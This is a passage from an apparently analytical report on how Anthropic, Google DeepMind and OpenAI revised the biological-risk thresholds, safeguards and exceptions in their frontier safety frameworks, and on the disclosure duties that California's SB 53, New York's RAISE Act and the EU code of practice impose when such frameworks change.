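| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Weaker |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Different outside reviewers can read different parts, as long as someone reads each part | Weaker, if no reviewer sees the whole |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A report can describe risks as of an earlier date | Mixed: less rushed, but less current |

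The trust's power to approve reviewers is the most valuable of these, since a company that picks its own examiner can pick a lenient one. Splitting a report among reviewers poses a specific danger for biology, because one reviewer might see only the evidence on what a model can do while another sees only the evidence on safeguards, and neither could judge whether the safeguards match the capability.

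### Google DeepMind's safeguards

Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, listed levels of security and of protection against misuse but left assigning them to particular thresholds for later. The February 2025 version came closer to setting rules. It recommended a security level for each critical capability level (CCL) and required a safety case, approved by an internal governance body, before general release of a model that reached a CCL.

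The revision also moved the trigger for safeguards from the alert to the CCL. Google therefore had to investigate further and draw up a response plan after the CBRN alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but it did not have to make a safety case.

In April 2026 the company raised the recommended security at its CBRN threshold, partly because of the risk from insiders, whom Anthropic had largely excluded a year earlier. This is the clearest tightening of a biological safeguard in any of the three companies' revisions. However, the company recommends this level of security without committing to it unconditionally, and the new tier for less severe attacks comes without a safety case.

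### Scoring the revisions

The table scores each revision on the four parts of the duty, for biological risk only. "Tighter" means the developer has to do more or do it sooner.

| Revision | Threshold | Safeguards | Exceptions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Looser for experts, clearer for novices | Little change | Looser | Same people, with a stricter burden of proof |
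| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Mixed | Tighter at the CCL, looser at an alert | Looser | Clearer |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Tighter | Looser, since the next level could stay undefined for longer | No change | No change |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Looser for experts, unclear for novices | More detailed, with a less definite result | Looser | Same people, with fewer regular checks |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | No change | Looser | No change | No change |
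| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Unclear | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Looser for novices, mixed for skilled teams | Looser | Looser | More outside review, mainly from 3.2 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No change, with a lower tier added | Tighter | Little change | Little change |

Adding up the entries would be misleading because it would give the insider exclusion the same weight as the end of a duty to pause. The exceptions column is still informative because no revision narrowed an exception.

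The companies' practices have moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 none of them ran biological safeguards like those Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent had by the summer of 2025. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some internal training because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic published Risk Reports in February and August 2026.

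Developers promised less over this period even as they took more precautions. In 2023 they made commitments about models that did not yet exist, so the commitments required no immediate action. When the models arrived, developers had to act on those commitments, and they kept the ones they could manage and rewrote some of the rest. The precautions are the better evidence of how safe today's models are, while the promises matter more for predicting how a company will behave when the next precaution is too expensive or too slow.

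### What the law requires when a framework changes

Until 2026 a company could rewrite its framework without explaining the changes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

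Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice must assess their framework at least every 12 months, keep a log of how and why they changed it, and give the EU's AI Office the updated text. Under all three sets of rules, a company may still raise its biological threshold or weaken the safeguards attached to it, but it mostly has to do so openly.

These duties apply to whichever document the company names as its legal framework. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law and as the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU code. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A company could therefore revise its better-known voluntary policy without a legal duty to justify the change, as long as the legal document stayed the same.

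For OpenAI the gap is narrower than it appears, because the legal document repeats the High and Critical definitions for biology. If OpenAI changed them there, it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days and present the change to two boards or board committees for oversight. It has also committed to assessing the document every year. OpenAI never explained why it removed the expert alternative in April 2025. A similar change would now require a written justification if it counted as material. OpenAI would make that judgement first, because its legal department oversees the update process.

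The two documents differ most on safeguards. Only the Preparedness Framework contains the clause on rivals. In the legal document, OpenAI states that it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. If OpenAI relaxed its biological safeguards because of a competitor, it would have to meet the Preparedness Framework's conditions and also show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the legal document. OpenAI defines "acceptable" itself, but it could now face a financial penalty in California if it doesn't follow that definition.
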